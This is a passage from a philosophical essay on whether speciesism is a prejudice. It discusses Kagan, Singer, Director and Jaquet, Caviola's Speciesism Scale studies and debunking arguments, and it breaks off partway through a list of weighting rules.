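Suppose an employer who bears Scorpios no ill will refuses to hire them because he has read that they are disloyal. His policy is irrational and denies good applicants work. On Allport's account he is prejudiced, since he thinks ill of a group without warrant. It is less clear that he is prejudiced on Fricker's account, because he may have no emotional investment in the belief and might drop it if shown a decent study. In Hellman's view he probably doesn't demean Scorpios either, because no society has a history of treating them as inferior and rejecting them doesn't express that they are. Eidelson thinks that respecting people as individuals involves attending to what they have made of their lives, so he could still object if the employer ignored an applicant's twenty years of faithful work for one firm. Lippert-Rasmussen would hesitate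 to call this group discrimination, because he reserves that term for groups that matter across much of social life, such as races and sexes.

Even Allport's charge no longer applies if the case changes slightly. The employer now has no opinion of Scorpios or any other sign. Each morning he asks an astrologer which applicant the stars favour that day, and he hires that one. This is at least as irrational, but he can't be prejudiced against a group because he has no attitude towards any group.

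A woman might give money only to strangers born on a Tuesday, simply because she likes Tuesdays. Her choice is arbitrary, because the day of someone's birth is no reason to help them. But she has formed no belief against the evidence, such as that these strangers are poorer or more deserving, and she wishes everyone else well. Whether she disrespects people born on other days depends on what she owes them. If she may spend the money on herself, a stranger born on a Wednesday has little reason to complain when she gives it to someone else. If she lets him drown because of his birthday, she plainly disrespects him, because she has treated his life as though it hardly mattered. Even then, most of us would sooner call her mad, and "prejudiced" seems the wrong word for her.

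McGinn, in *About Speciesism*, classes the mistreatment of animals with racism and with judging people by their clothes, hairstyle or accent. He thinks these are all prejudices because they rely irrationally on features that show little or nothing of moral importance. A birthday is no more informative than a hairstyle, so on this description the Tuesday donor would be prejudiced too. But she doesn't seem to have a low opinion of anybody. People who judge by accent usually think they have learnt something about the speaker, such as that he is stupid or can't be trusted, and this opinion is what makes them prejudiced.

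The case closest to the dispute about speciesism is a sincere theorist who concludes, after years of work, that only beings who can plan for their own future matter morally for their own sake. She has read her opponents carefully, keeps pigs and is fond of them, and would give up her theory if somebody found a convincing objection. Suppose the theory is false, and pigs and newborn babies matter a great deal. Acting on it could then have terrible results, but she has handled the evidence well and wishes no one harm.

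A critic could still say that she disrespects babies and pigs, since she gives their interests less weight than they are due. By that standard, every mistake about moral status is disrespectful, even when the people making it are trying hard to respect whatever deserves it. Some environmental philosophers think that trees matter for their own sake. If they are right, Singer also draws the boundary in the wrong place, because he includes only sentient beings. They would call him mistaken, but it would be strange to call him prejudiced against trees.

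We therefore need to distinguish several criticisms. A view is mistaken if it is false, as the theorist's is. A choice is arbitrary if nothing relevant supports it, as with the Tuesday donor. A person is prejudiced if something is wrong with his attitude to a group. A man who assumes without checking that his foreign neighbour is a thief is prejudiced even if he happens to be right. A view is morally offensive if the people it concerns could reasonably resent it. The theorist's view might well be offensive to the parents of a disabled baby, however honestly she reached it. Singer's own views about disabled infants have drawn furious protests from disability campaigners, many of whom would say they are protesting against prejudice.

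### Kagan's test for a mere prejudice

Kagan's 2016 paper on what is wrong with speciesism gives his own account of prejudice in terms of evidence. *Speciesism, Prejudice, and Epistemic Peer Disagreement* quotes the main passage, in which he says that you are prejudiced if you hold a view on "evidence that you wouldn't otherwise consider adequate". This measures your evidence against the standard you use elsewhere. Someone who won't trust a used car until a mechanic has inspected it, but decides that women can't drive because his aunt once had a minor accident, has lowered his standard for a conclusion he likes. Kagan thinks racists and sexists typically defend themselves with factual claims about intelligence or moral character that they hold on evidence they would reject in any other matter.

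Kagan then asks whether someone who favours humans must be doing the same. It may seem to her on reflection that human suffering counts for more, and she may have no factual claim to defend. If she gives some initial weight to moral intuitions on other questions, such as whether it is wrong to break a promise to a dying friend, she has not lowered her standard for this one, and Kagan concludes that her view is not a prejudice. The bystander could pass the test in the same way.

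Kagan adds that Singer relies on intuition too. Singer answers those who think human pain matters more than equal animal pain by saying that "pain is pain", and BioEdge (2025) quotes Kagan asking what argument lies behind that remark. In a passage quoted in Hopster's *The Speciesism Debate* (2019), Kagan says it would be hard to find anything except intuition to support a moral line between sentient and non-sentient beings. If Singer may rely on intuition there, the speciesist may rely on intuition to draw a line between humans and animals, and her view is "no more a mere prejudice than sentientism".

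In *Why Speciesism is Wrong*, Singer (2016) replies that Kagan has misunderstood his argument, which was about a bias in how much weight people give to animals' interests. Someone could reason very carefully and still give too little weight to a pig's pain, so showing that she followed her own standards of evidence would not clear her of that bias.

This is a fair reply if Singer's case rests on the principle of equal consideration, but then the word "prejudice" adds nothing to his case. Kagan has a separate objection to the principle, and Jaquet takes that objection further. At other times, Singer has used the word to question his opponents' honesty. He once said that most philosophers reconcile human equality with animal inequality by arguments "that can only be described as devious". In 2003 he called speciesism "a prejudice that survives because it is convenient for the dominant group".

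Wertheimer quotes the 2003 remark in *Understanding Speciesism* and calls it an ad hominem attack, but says such attacks can legitimately lower the value of a witness's testimony by showing that he is prejudiced, "without touching its truth". If moral intuitions are evidence, the many people who feel that humans count for more are witnesses, and Singer has a strong motive to discredit them. He can do so by showing that self-interest has corrupted their judgement, which is partly a question for psychology. Merely saying that they give pigs too little weight isn't enough, because they dispute that.

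People who aren't committed to Singer's theory have also objected to Kagan's account. In *Kagan on Speciesism and Modal Personism*, Doran Smolkin (2017) criticises it, then defends the best version he can find of the view Kagan prefers to speciesism, and finally raises problems for that view too. So someone can reject Kagan's definition of a mere prejudice without thinking that every sentient being's interests count equally.

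One weakness of Kagan's test is that it compares a person's belief only with that person's other beliefs, so it treats careless people more leniently than careful ones. A man who believes whatever he last heard in the pub, on any subject, might hear there that immigrants are thieves and believe it. He passes the test because he would accept equally weak evidence for nearly anything else. On Albersmeier's account he is still prejudiced, because he could do better if he tried.

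Kagan also says that you are prejudiced *if* you lower your standards, and he calls lowering them a "sign" of prejudice. This doesn't show that someone who keeps to her standards is free of prejudice, just as the absence of a rash doesn't show that a child is free of measles. To clear the speciesist, Kagan needs the stronger claim that people are prejudiced *only* if they lower their standards. The cases of the man in the pub and the landlord whose beliefs about Catholics are all true give us reason to doubt that claim.

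### Whether a consistent racist would pass

Hopster objects that Kagan never explains why a racist or sexist couldn't use the same defence. The racist could say that it matters whether a pain belongs to a white man, instead of whether it belongs to a human. He would be what Appiah calls an intrinsic racist, someone who prefers his own race as such. If it seems to him that white people's pain counts for more, and he trusts his moral intuitions about other things, he passes Kagan's test as easily as the bystander does.

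Kagan might answer that real racists are not like this, because they argue from supposed facts. Wertheimer's account of how racists thought suggests that this is only partly true. He says they took skin colour only as a sign that someone belonged to a different natural kind, and thought that belonging to a different kind was a reason to count the person's interests differently. Biology has undermined the factual belief in racial kinds, but a racist could have based the moral belief that such a difference matters on intuition. Under Kagan's test, he would be prejudiced because of his false biology, but not because of his moral belief.

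Wertheimer does not rely on evidence to explain what is wrong with racists today. He lists reasons for a society that ignores race, among them that it is fairer and works better for everyone, and he says that a person who can't see this is "not just mistaken about some fact". In his view, something is wrong with such a person "as a human being", though it may not be their fault. Although Wertheimer defends favouring humans, this judgement is much harsher than any that Kagan's test can support.

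Kagan can say more, since he gives intuitions only presumptive weight, so the consistent racist still has to reconcile his intuition with his others. If he discovered that his own grandmother had been black, he would probably not conclude that his toothache now mattered less, and this should make him wonder whether he ever believed that race affects how much pain matters. A critic of speciesism can similarly ask the bystander whether he would think his own pain less important if a doctor told him that, despite appearances, he belonged to another species. Many people would say no, and they then have some reason to doubt that species was what they cared about. But this tests whether the view is true, and a racist who readily accepted that his own pain mattered less would pass again.

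It may be better to accept that the consistent racist is not prejudiced in Kagan's sense, and to say that he is nonetheless mistaken and his view deeply offensive. But then Kagan's defence of the speciesist establishes less than it seemed to, because it also clears the racist of prejudice, and everyone still condemns him.

### Disagreement between equally careful philosophers

Samuel Director accepts Kagan's conclusion but thinks Kagan's argument for it has convinced few people, so he gives another in *Speciesism, Prejudice, and Epistemic Peer Disagreement*. He does not defend speciesism itself. He relies on the idea of epistemic peers, who are people roughly equal in how well they reason about some subject, how familiar they are with the evidence and arguments, and how sincerely they look for the truth. His argument, slightly shortened, runs as follows.

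1. Some critic of speciesism and some defender of it are epistemic peers on the question, and they know it.
2. The critic must therefore think that the defender reasons as well, is as well informed and is as sincere about speciesism as she is herself.
3. If the critic thinks that the defender's belief is a prejudice, she thinks it irrational, dismissive of the evidence and ill-intentioned.
4. She can't rationally think this of someone she regards as her peer.
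5. So she can't rationally think that the defender's belief is a prejudice.

To support the first step, Director lists well-known philosophers on both sides. Singer, McMahan and Tom Regan reject speciesism, while Bernard Williams, Thomas Scanlon, Martha Nussbaum and about two dozen others either endorse it or, in his view, hold positions that imply it. He finds it implausible that all the defenders are less rational, less informed or less honest than all the critics, and his argument needs only one defender and one critic who are peers. If a critic insists that no such pair exists, he replies that one could exist, which would be enough to show that speciesism *need* not be a prejudice.

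The third step is the weakest part of the argument. Director defines prejudice by the three faults in that step, and he says that he relies only on their being *sufficient*, so that anyone who has all three is prejudiced. But the step requires each fault to be *necessary*, so that anyone who is prejudiced has all three. A doctor may know that a patient with a fever, a stiff neck and a certain bacterium in his spinal fluid has meningitis, but she can't rule out meningitis merely because a patient has no fever. Likewise, a critic can admit that the defender is sincere and still call her belief a prejudice, if prejudice does not always require bad intentions.

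The third step is false as a claim about what is necessary for prejudice, at least on most of the accounts already described. The man who thinks that women have purer souls than men can be well-intentioned. Director draws his third fault partly from Singer's remark about "devious" arguments, but an argument is devious when the person giving it is dishonest. That is different from wishing a group harm, since a person can hate a group sincerely or argue dishonestly for a policy that hurts nobody.

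Director could repair the step by claiming only that a prejudiced person must have *at least one* of the three faults. The critic has to credit her peer with being as rational, well informed and sincere as she is, so she could not accuse the peer of any of these faults without accusing herself. This version is valid, and it can still count the well-meaning sexist as prejudiced, since he presumably ignores some evidence. But Begby would reject it, because he thinks that people can be prejudiced while reasoning well from the information they have. Anyone who thinks that prejudice is disrespect would also reject it, if an intelligent and honest person can give a group less than its due.

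Even the repaired argument depends heavily on the first step. Under one of the definitions Director uses, from Thomas Kelly, peers are equal in intelligence, thoughtfulness and "freedom from bias". A critic who thinks that speciesists are biased already denies that they are her peers on this question. She can grant that Scanlon and Nussbaum are outstanding philosophers, since clever and careful people often reason badly about one subject. Director answers that she may not deny that they are her peers just because she finds their conclusion false or their arguments bad, as otherwise nobody would ever have a peer who disagreed. That is reasonable, but she may have other grounds for suspecting bias, such as the fact that most defenders of speciesism grew up eating meat and would find it inconvenient to stop.

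Director rejects this objection because theists also want their view to be true, and we don't call them insincere for that reason alone. He also cites Kagan, who agreed with Singer for nearly forty years before changing his mind, which doesn't look like rationalising what he had always wanted to believe. Kagan is an awkward example, though, because he never wholeheartedly endorsed speciesism and argued that most people hold a different view. More seriously, Director applies a different standard to past racists. If sincere and well-informed people once disagreed about racial equality, his argument implies that the racists among them were not prejudiced. He doubts there were such cases, because racists had so much to gain "both socially and financially" that we should question their sincerity. But people who eat animals also have something to gain. Director could reply that slave owners had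 far more to gain, but he would then have to show that a lifetime of cheap meat is too small a benefit to distort anyone's judgement.

Director also denies that there could be peer disagreement about racism today, since anyone can look up the evidence against it. This answers extrinsic racists, who make factual claims, but not intrinsic ones. If an intrinsic racist is as clever, well read and sincere as the people who argue with him, Director can deny that he is their peer only by saying that no one who thinks clearly could be an intrinsic racist. Singer says much the same about speciesists.

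Director accepts one troubling result, that someone can be racist without being prejudiced. Imagine a man who grows up in a remote community, never meets anyone of another race, and learns from everyone around him that other races are morally inferior. One day he meets a man from another remote community, who learnt there that all races are equal, but from equally bad arguments. The two are equally intelligent, informed and sincere. Director says that the first man is a racist but not prejudiced, and compares him with someone whom an evil demon deceives about the whole external world, and whose evidence justifies his false beliefs.

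This verdict on the isolated man is humane, but it weakens Director's argument that if a person can endorse speciesism without prejudice, she can consistently keep it while rejecting racism because it is prejudiced. We reject the isolated man's racism too, though on Director's own account it is not prejudiced. If he treated strangers of another race as inferiors, he would wrong them, however little we blamed him. So something besides prejudice must be wrong with racism, and a critic of speciesism can argue that counting a pig's pain for less than a woman's is equally wrong, even if the person who does so is as blameless as the isolated man.

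## What psychological studies show about bias towards humans

When philosophers say that most people are prejudiced in favour of humans, their claim is partly psychological, but for a long time hardly any psychologists tested it. For *The Psychology of Speciesism*, the Oxford psychologist Caviola searched seventy years of psychology journals and found fewer than 30 articles on speciesism, against almost 3,000 on racism. In *The Moral Standing of Animals*, Caviola, Everett and Faber (2018) built a short questionnaire, the Speciesism Scale, to make the claim testable.

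### Measuring the preference for humans

After taking advice from Singer, Horta and the legal scholar Steven Wise, the researchers put 27 statements to 1,108 Americans through a website where people do small tasks for pay. They looked for statements that people tended to accept or reject together, and cut the list to six. People rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Five of the statements are that animals always count for less than humans morally, that humans may use animals however they want, and that it is acceptable to keep animals in circuses, to trade them like possessions, and to perform medical experiments on them that we would not perform on any human. The sixth is that chimpanzees should have basic legal rights, and disagreeing with it raises a person's score.

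The scale is reliable. Each person's answers to the six statements are largely consistent with one another. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of this consistency with a maximum of 1, was .81 in the first sample. When 333 people filled in the questionnaire again after four weeks, their two sets of scores correlated at .88, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match.

It is less certain that the scale measures speciesism. None of its six statements gives a reason for favouring humans. The original list included one saying that some beings matter more "just because they belong to a certain species", but Caviola and colleagues dropped it because it overlapped with the statement that animals always count for less. The bystander would accept the statement they kept, but so would the farmer who thinks pigs count for less because they cannot reason. The average score in the first sample was 3.64,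 slightly on the disagreeing side of the midpoint, so the scale is better for comparing how strongly people favour humans than for showing whether most people do.

To separate species from beliefs about animals' minds, the researchers asked 140 people to divide 100 points between pairs of charities, and promised to donate $100 in the same proportions. On average, people gave 68 points to a charity for humans and 32 to one for animals, and 69 to one for dogs and 31 to one for pigs. When the choice was between severely mentally disabled humans and chimpanzees, the humans got 72 points, although the same people rated the chimpanzees as more intelligent and about equally capable of suffering. In all three pairs, people with higher speciesism scores gave more to the favoured charity, even after the researchers controlled for each person's beliefs about intelligence and suffering. The farmer's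 reason can't explain the chimpanzee result, but species isn't the only explanation left, because donors might have been thinking of the disabled people's parents.

In another experiment, 99 students at a British university chose whether to give written feedback to a homeless charity or to one seeking legal rights for chimpanzees. Each extra point on the scale multiplied the odds of choosing the homeless charity by about 3.4. That is a large effect, but one of the scale's six statements is about legal rights for chimpanzees, so the scale and the choice partly measured the same thing. The students had also filled in the scale first, and some may have wanted to act consistently with their answers. Students who then chose beef jerky or pork crackling as a snack had higher scores than those who chose peanuts or rice crackers, but the scale narrowly failed to predict the choice once the researchers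 allowed for other factors.

### What the link with racism shows

A separate group of 242 Americans completed the speciesism scale and standard questionnaires on other attitudes. Their speciesism scores correlated at .42 with social dominance orientation, a preference for hierarchy between groups.

| Attitude | Correlation with speciesism | After allowing for social dominance orientation |
|---|---|---|
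| Racism | .32 | .01 |
| Sexism | .41 | .20 |
| Homophobia | .17 | .04 |
| Empathic concern | −.46 | −.31 |

People who favoured humans more strongly tended to be more prejudiced against other people, but the tendency was modest. Speciesism correlated with racism at .32, so differences in racism statistically account for about a tenth of the differences in speciesism. Differences in homophobia account for about 3 per cent. Many people can therefore score high on one scale and low on another.

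Controlling for social dominance orientation almost eliminated speciesism's links with racism and homophobia, as we would expect if a general liking for hierarchy contributed to all three attitudes. But the researchers measured everything at once, so they can't tell which attitude came first. They also point out that favouring humans is the accepted norm in Western societies. People who defend existing arrangements scored somewhat higher on the speciesism scale, but the same people might score low in a society of vegetarians.

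Even if speciesism and racism were proven to have a common source, that would not show that favouring humans is a mistake. Caviola and colleagues conclude that speciesism is a psychological prejudice, but they count any negativity towards a group as prejudice. Caviola calls the research "purely descriptive", then suggests that speciesism's relation to racism might make us question whether speciesism is wrong too. The students' choice of charity is a reason to be cautious about that step. Those who chose the chimpanzee charity had less empathic concern and a greater liking for hierarchy than those who chose the homeless charity. The researchers give this little weight, partly because an online pilot didn't show the same pattern. But if every later study had found it, we would not have inferred that chimpanzees ought not to have rights. We would have said that people can support a good cause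 for many reasons, and a defender of speciesism can say the same about the correlation with racism.

### Where the intuition comes from

Psychology might also weaken the case for speciesism by discrediting the intuition behind it. Kagan's defence of speciesists rests on their intuition that human pain counts for more. Hopster answers that some intuitions are less reliable than others, and that we can sometimes discredit one by finding out what causes it. Philosophers call this a debunking argument.

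1. A certain process explains why it seems to us that humans matter more.
2. That process does not tend to produce true moral beliefs.
3. So the fact that it seems to us that humans matter more does not justify believing it.

Hopster gives the example of disgust, which evolved to protect us from harmful food and parasites, so if a practice seems wrong to us only because it disgusts us, we have reason to distrust the impression. Self-interest is a more familiar reason for distrust. If a judge is sure that a company did nothing illegal, but turns out to own half of it, we stop treating his confidence as evidence.

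Jaquet's first debunking argument was about eating meat. Most people dislike hurting animals but eat them anyway, and they can ease the conflict by deciding that animals matter less. In some experiments that Caviola and colleagues review, people credited animals with less of a mind when they had just eaten meat or expected to eat it soon, which fits this explanation. Hopster finds the argument interesting but incomplete, because eating meat may be one source of the belief that animals matter less without being the main one. Jaquet also counted as speciesist anyone who thinks that humans differ from other animals in some morally relevant way, a definition so broad that it includes even Singer.

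Jaquet now favours a wider explanation, popular among psychologists, that people tend to discriminate against outsiders of every sort and see animals as outsiders. In the subtitle of a 2022 paper on this tribalism, he calls such origins embarrassing. They are embarrassing because racism seems to come from the same tendency, and people don't trust a racist's intuitions about whose pain matters.

The second step of the argument is harder to establish than it looks. Group loyalty clearly misleads people about some things, such as whether their own team committed a foul. But to know that it misleads us about the pig, we would already have to know that belonging to our group makes no difference to how much weight we should give a pain, which the bystander denies. Love for our children also makes us partial, but few people conclude that we owe them no more than we owe a stranger's children.

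A defender of speciesism can also question the origins of the opposing intuition that equal interests deserve equal weight. It may come from childhood lessons about taking turns, or from a capacity for sympathy that evolved because it helped our relatives. Neither seems to be a way of detecting how much a pig's pain matters. If having a causal history were enough to discredit an intuition, every moral intuition would be discredited, including Singer's. A critic of speciesism therefore needs to show that his own intuition has a better history than his opponent's.

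A critic of speciesism will probably say that favouring humans is convenient for humans, whereas equal consideration would require them to give up cheap meat and many medical experiments. In *Understanding Speciesism*, Wertheimer raises the same suspicion about the critics. He says that those who want to relax the laws on infanticide and euthanasia stand to benefit from their own proposals, while their opponents accept heavy duties of care and gain little. It is hard to believe that any philosopher gave up speciesism to save on nursing costs, but few meat-eaters consciously formed their view of pigs so that they could keep eating them, and the debunking argument is still supposed to apply to them.

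Hopster also suggests that it would count against the preference for humans if that preference turned out to be quick and cursory, while the egalitarian view emerged only after sustained reflection. But in a later experiment, reported in *Liking but devaluing animals*, Caviola and Capraro (2020) found that people gave humans more priority over animals when asked to think deliberatively than when asked to think emotionally. Deliberation weakened their preference for dogs over other animals. Thinking over a survey question is hardly sustained reflection, and people may use the time to invent excuses. Still, the result is some evidence against the view that favouring humans is a reflex that people would overcome by thinking.

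Even if the debunking argument succeeds, it settles little. Wertheimer remarks that an accusation of prejudice discredits a witness without showing that her testimony is false. A lawyer who proves that a witness hates the defendant has given the jury a reason to ignore her, but the defendant may still be guilty. Wertheimer adds that the tactic is most tempting when there is little evidence except testimony and most of it goes against you, which he thinks is the critics' position. If we disregard everyone's feeling that the woman's pain counts for more than the pig's, we lose some evidence for that view, but we don't gain any evidence that the two pains count equally.

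### Whether most people are speciesists

Some philosophers deny that there is any widespread speciesist belief to debunk. Travis Timmerman argued in a 2018 paper that even people who call themselves speciesists probably aren't, and Jaquet replies to him and to two similar challenges.

Timmerman relies on two imaginary children of human parents. Anomaly looks like any other baby, but a mutation has made her a different species by her DNA, and she will never be cleverer than a dog. Innocent Irene has human DNA and a similar mental disability, but Dr Moreau has given her a drug that makes her look like a dog. If DNA makes someone human, Anomaly isn't human, and if bodily form does, Irene isn't. Yet hardly anyone would rank either below other people. Timmerman infers that self-described speciesists would give up the claim that all humans have a higher status than all non-humans once they saw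 what it implied, and so never really believed it. He compares them with Keegan, a vegan who says it is wrong to eat any animal but has forgotten about oysters, which Timmerman thinks can't feel.

Jaquet thinks that most people would insist that Anomaly and Irene are both human and would blame the definitions of species, though he admits this is a guess. His reply about Keegan is stronger. Keegan changes his mind when he remembers the oysters, which he could not have done unless he had believed the original claim.

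Kagan's challenge uses Superman and ET, neither of whom is human. When Lex Luthor tortures Superman with Kryptonite, nobody in the audience thinks Superman's pain matters less because he isn't human. Kagan concludes that people favour modal persons, beings who are or could have been persons, rather than humans as such. Wertheimer, who defends speciesism, likewise points to the elves, imps and aliens whom people in every society have imagined as their moral equals. The critic Steve Sapontzis replied that we see aliens as equals only if they look human, which Wertheimer calls a gross distortion of the stories.

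Jaquet answers with the example of Barb, a white woman who is rude to a black cashier and says she can't be racist because she has nothing against Asians or Latinos. Exempting Superman may not excuse us any more than exempting Asians and Latinos excuses Barb. Jaquet also doubts that people would exempt intelligent aliens if they had to choose between them and humans. *Humans first* (Caviola, Schubert and colleagues, 2022) investigated, in six studies with 2,217 participants, whether people favour humans because of their mental capacities or because they are human. In one study that Jaquet describes, participants could save either a human or an Atlan, a member of an imaginary alien species with minds like ours. Over half would save the human, and a third would toss a coin. When the alternative was a newly discovered ape with similar mental abilities, 85 per cent chose the human.

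These results are strong evidence against the idea that only minds matter to people, but it is less clear what else does. If being human were the only other consideration, the Atlan and the ape should have fared equally well. Participants may have had a low opinion of apes in particular, or doubted that this one was so intelligent. People might also rescue a human first without thinking the other's life is worth less, just as they might rescue a compatriot before a foreigner.

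People may also use species as a rough guide to who can reason and is self-aware. Jaquet takes this idea from Stijn Bruers, who doesn't deny that speciesism exists. If the idea is right, most people are like an imagined Dr Smith, who gives a scarce heart drug to white patients because it seldom works for black ones. She isn't racist, because when she learns that genetic ancestry predicts the drug's effect better than race does, she goes by ancestry instead. Jaquet then imagines glasses that make beings with these mental abilities appear to shine. If species were only a rough guide, people would buy the glasses and start treating babies who didn't shine as they now treat pigs. He is surely right that they wouldn't. He suggests that people mention intelligence to rationalise a preference they already have. That may be true of meat-eaters under questioning, but Williams observed that in other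 settings people openly give "it's a human being" as their reason.

Someone could reply that people still favour humans out of habit. A child who learns to fear snakes because many are dangerous may go on fearing them all, even after finding a better way to identify the dangerous ones. Jaquet thinks tribalism is a likelier explanation, and adds that a person who now favours humans because of their species is a speciesist however the habit began. His second point seems right, but the origin still matters to the debunking argument. If people first favoured humans because humans can reason and make plans, their intuition began as a crude response to something that may matter morally, and a critic could no longer dismiss it as mere loyalty to their own group.

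## Whether the charge assumes who is owed equal treatment

One of Singer's arguments concerns only how much an interest should weigh. It doesn't depend on how people came to favour humans, or on whether their attitudes are faulty. Jaquet, in *What's Wrong with Speciesism*, finds the argument in both *Animal Liberation* and Singer's later *Practical Ethics*, and sets it out roughly as follows.

1. Like interests deserve equal consideration.
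2. If like interests deserve equal consideration, then a human's interest and an animal's equal interest deserve equal consideration.
3. Therefore, a human's interest and an animal's equal interest deserve equal consideration.

Jaquet imagines Hugh, a human who enjoys listening to Chopin, and Pete, a pig who enjoys wallowing in mud. If the music benefits Hugh as much as the mud benefits Pete, their interests are equal. A speciesist who gives Hugh's interest more weight because he is human must therefore reject one of the premises. Which one she should reject depends on what "like" means.

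### Two meanings of "like interests"

In his 2016 paper, Kagan distinguished two meanings of the phrase and argued that Singer's argument fails on both. Jaquet presents this objection as a dilemma.

Two interests can be called alike when they make the same difference to the well-being of the beings who have them. The first premise then conflicts with other beliefs that many people hold. Kagan imagines two prisoners who are equally miserable for the same length of time, one innocent and the other serving a just sentence for a horrible crime. If the innocent prisoner's suffering should count for more, interests that are alike in this sense don't always deserve equal weight.

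Jaquet adds two more apparent exceptions. Suppose we can increase the well-being of either an extremely unhappy person or a very happy one by the same amount. Most people think we should help the unhappy person. Most people also think a mother should give more weight to her own child's interests than to a stranger's equal interests.

None of these cases involves animals, and they don't show that species is another exception. But Singer's argument needs a principle with no exceptions. Once he admits some, he has to explain why species isn't another, and his opponents will want that explanation before they accept the principle.

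On the other meaning, two interests are alike when they are alike in every morally relevant way. Hardly anyone could then object to the first premise. If guilt is relevant, the guilty man's interest in relief is not like the innocent man's, so the prisoners are no longer a counterexample. But the second premise becomes controversial. It is true only if Hugh's and Pete's interests are alike in every relevant way, which requires that species be irrelevant. The speciesist thinks that species is relevant, so the argument begs the question against her.

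### Singer's reply about punishment

Singer replied that he meant interests of equal size. According to Jaquet, Singer argued that the principle of equal consideration can allow for punishment, because punishing the guilty usually deters future crimes. Together, the interests of everyone who might become a victim will often outweigh the prisoner's interest in going free.

Deterrence explains why we may lock the guilty man up, but Kagan asked whether his misery counts for less once he is in prison. Suppose the guilty prisoner and the innocent one have equally bad toothache, and the prison nurse has one painkiller left. Nobody outside will learn whom she gave it to, so her choice can't deter anyone. If she should prefer the innocent man because he is innocent, Singer's principle is false. Some people will think she should toss a coin, because toothache is not part of the guilty man's sentence.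 But many people believe that deserved suffering matters less, and Jaquet is right that appealing to deterrence doesn't accommodate their belief.

Singer could accommodate the exception for children by restricting his principle to how much interests matter apart from anyone's special relationships. A mother can think that she owes her child more without thinking that it matters more than other children. But Jaquet finds that this restriction also allows a form of speciesism. Someone could hold that humans and pigs matter equally in themselves but that humans owe each other special consideration, as family members do. The bystander could then say that he spared the woman because she was a fellow human, and Singer could not use the restricted principle to object.

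Jaquet is a utilitarian and suspects that all these exceptions are illusions. He thinks evolution probably gave us the intuitions about guilt and about relatives. We may prefer to help the unhappy because we treat well-being like money, which does less good to someone who already has plenty. Singer's principle may therefore be true, but Jaquet objects that Singer's argument gives little reason to accept it to people who don't already.

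### From human equality to equality for all

Jaquet also argues that choosing the first meaning doesn't save Singer from begging the question. The second premise is then uncontroversial, since everyone agrees that if all equal interests deserve equal weight, those of humans and pigs do. But speciesism is by definition the view that some equal interests deserve more weight than others, so anyone who holds it already rejects the first premise. Singer himself offers equal consideration "as an alternative to speciesism", but merely stating an alternative to a view doesn't refute it.

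As it stands, this diagnosis would make every valid argument beg the question, since anyone who denies the conclusion of a valid argument has to deny at least one premise. A man who believes that whales are fish must deny either that whales suckle their young or that no fish does. We don't beg the question against him by using those premises, because he can check both without first deciding whether whales are fish. So the fact that speciesists must reject Singer's principle doesn't show that it begs the question against them. That depends on whether they have any reason to accept it that doesn't depend on already rejecting speciesism.

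Singer thinks they have one, because they already believe in human equality. In Jaquet's version, he argues:

1. All humans are equal.
2. If they are, their equality consists in a moral rule that equal interests deserve equal consideration.
3. Therefore, equal interests deserve equal consideration.

Singer supports the second step by pointing out that humans don't all have any one capacity to the same degree. Some people are stronger, cleverer or kinder than others. If we are nonetheless equal, our equality can't be a fact about our abilities and must be a rule about how to count people's interests. Bonnie Steinbock's *Speciesism and the Idea of Equality* (1978) explains what Singer concludes about racism in *Animal Liberation*. He doesn't think the racist's basic moral mistake is to believe that black people are less intelligent. In his view, even if this were true, it wouldn't justify giving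 their needs and interests less consideration. This is surely right, as nobody wants equality to depend on intelligence test results.

Jaquet objects to both steps. He says that "all humans are equal" could mean either that humans have the same capacities or that they count equally, and concludes that the first step is neither true nor false until the second specifies which meaning is intended. That conclusion seems hasty, because most people who say that all humans are equal know they aren't talking about abilities, and they can mean something moral by it before they have worked out exactly what.

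Jaquet's objection to the second step is much stronger. Singer needs a conclusion that covers every being with interests, but he draws it from a belief about humans. People who hold that belief could explain it by a narrower principle, that all equal human interests deserve equal weight. This principle rules out racism and also forbids discounting someone's pain because she did badly at school. Jaquet adds that it fits better than Singer's with the common belief that *only* humans are equal.

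The narrower principle doesn't exclude pigs. It leaves open how much their interests count, just as a trade union's rule that every member gets the same strike pay leaves open who may join. A person could therefore accept the principle and also give pigs' interests equal weight. But to get from the narrower principle to his own, Singer needs another premise, such as that species makes no difference to the weight of an interest, and this is what he set out to prove.

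Singer might answer that his principle explains human equality better because it is simpler. It doesn't mention species, so we needn't ask why species should matter. Simplicity counts in favour of an explanation, but it may not count for much here. Singer's remarks on racism impressed us because intelligence doesn't affect how much a person's pain matters. Someone who holds the narrower principle can explain that fact almost as simply, by saying that clever and slow people are equally human.

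### Whether "treat likes alike" is empty

Lawyers have had a similar argument about equality between people. In *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982), the legal scholar Peter Westen claimed that the principle of treating likes alike has lasted for thousands of years because it has no content. He argued that we need other values to determine which people and treatments are alike before we can apply the principle, and that once we have those values, we no longer need it.

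Suppose a headteacher tells her staff to treat like pupils alike, and two pupils arrive late. One overslept and the other was looking after his sick father. A teacher can't tell from the instruction whether the two pupils are alike. He has to decide whether caring for a parent excuses lateness, and if it does, he can excuse the second pupil without considering the first. Steven Burton's *Comment on "Empty Ideas"* quotes Westen's general claim that statements of equality "logically entail (and necessarily collapse into) simpler statements of rights". Westen also held that talk of equality causes so much confusion that we should give it up.

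On Kagan's second meaning, Singer's first premise is an example of the principle Westen attacked. We can't apply "Give like interests equal weight" to Hugh and Pete until we know whether a difference of species makes their interests unlike. Once we know that, we can compare the two interests directly.

Anthony D'Amato replied in *Is Equality a Totally Empty Idea?* that Westen's thesis is so absolute that one counterexample would defeat it, and he offered a hypothetical case from his constitutional law classes. A family example also seems to work. A father who owes his two daughters no pocket money gives the elder five pounds and the younger nothing, for no reason. The younger daughter can complain, although she had no right to the money and would have had no complaint if neither had received any. He wronged her by treating her worse than her sister. Westen could say that she has a right to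 whatever her sister gets, but that is hardly a simpler right that could replace equality.

The boy next door got nothing from the father either, and he can't complain. The idea of equal treatment doesn't explain why the younger daughter has a claim to the same as her sister and he doesn't. We know that she has one and he doesn't because we know roughly what fathers owe their children. The example may show that equality isn't superfluous, but it also shows that we need to know whom a standard of equality covers before we can use it. A critic of speciesism who thinks the pig is like the younger daughter, and not like the boy next door, needs a further reason for thinking so.

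### Three rules that forbid racism

Director illustrates speciesism with a choice between sparing a human and sparing an animal "five identical units of pain". Assuming identical units lets us avoid arguing about who would feel more, although, as Wertheimer would point out, nobody can measure pain in such units. Suppose an adult human, a human infant and a pig each face five units of pain, and people weigh these pains by one of three rules.

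- Rule A gives the pain of humans a weight of 1 and the pain of other beings a weight of 0.2.
- Rule B gives the pain of all sentient beings a weight of 1.
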